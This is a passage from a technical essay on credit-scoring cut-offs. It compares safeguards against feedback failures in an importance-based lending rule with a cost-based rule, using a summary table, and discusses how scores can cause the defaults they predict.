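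The lender can build this sample from its 100 random approvals and a random 5% of its ordinary loans, or 500 loans a month. It would need about two years of these loans to detect a drop in the debt coefficient from 0.16 to 0.128. Hardt's estimate from three successive models is quicker, but it works only if outside conditions don't change.

### What the safeguards leave unsolved

The table shows what remains of each failure with the safeguards in place, and whether that failure would still occur if the lender based the cut-off on its costs.

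| Failure | Main safeguard | What remains | With a cost-based cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings from a high gain | Step limit and dead band | A less exact cut-off | Disappears |
| Overreaction to late outcomes | Waiting for loans to mature | Slow response | Slow response remains |
| Noise and correlated features | Averaging and dead band | Importance still depends on which features are included | Mostly disappears |
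| Insider adds a feature to loosen the limit | One-way rule or hard bounds | Needless tightening, or changes within the bounds | Disappears |
| No outcomes for declined applicants | Random approvals | Harm to some borrowers | Remains |
| Wrong cut-off in a recession | Default rates near the cut-off | The rule resists the correction | Disappears once losses are known |
| Applicants hide debts | Default rates near the cut-off | Some unprofitable loans | Remains |
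| Refusals or low scores cause defaults | Comparison group | Effects too small to detect | Remains |

The swings disappear because the lender's linear model gives the same coefficients at any cut-off, so the cost calculation returns 0.625 wherever the lender starts. Under the importance rule, the safeguards can hinder a correction. If a manager sees the losses in the recession and lowers the cut-off to 0.375, *I* falls to 0.12. With a gain of 1, the rule's next cut-off would be 0.55. Bounds of 0.50 and 0.75 would have blocked the manager's change altogether.

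A cost-based rule alone doesn't solve the problem of scores that cause the defaults they predict. Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company would want to limit such defaults if it aimed to forecast accurately, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from other borrowers, because a score does better on the second aim when it causes defaults. A cost-based rule would likewise count each of these defaults as evidence that the borrower was too risky. To find out whether the score had caused them, the lender would have to compare these borrowers with similar ones whom the score had not affected.
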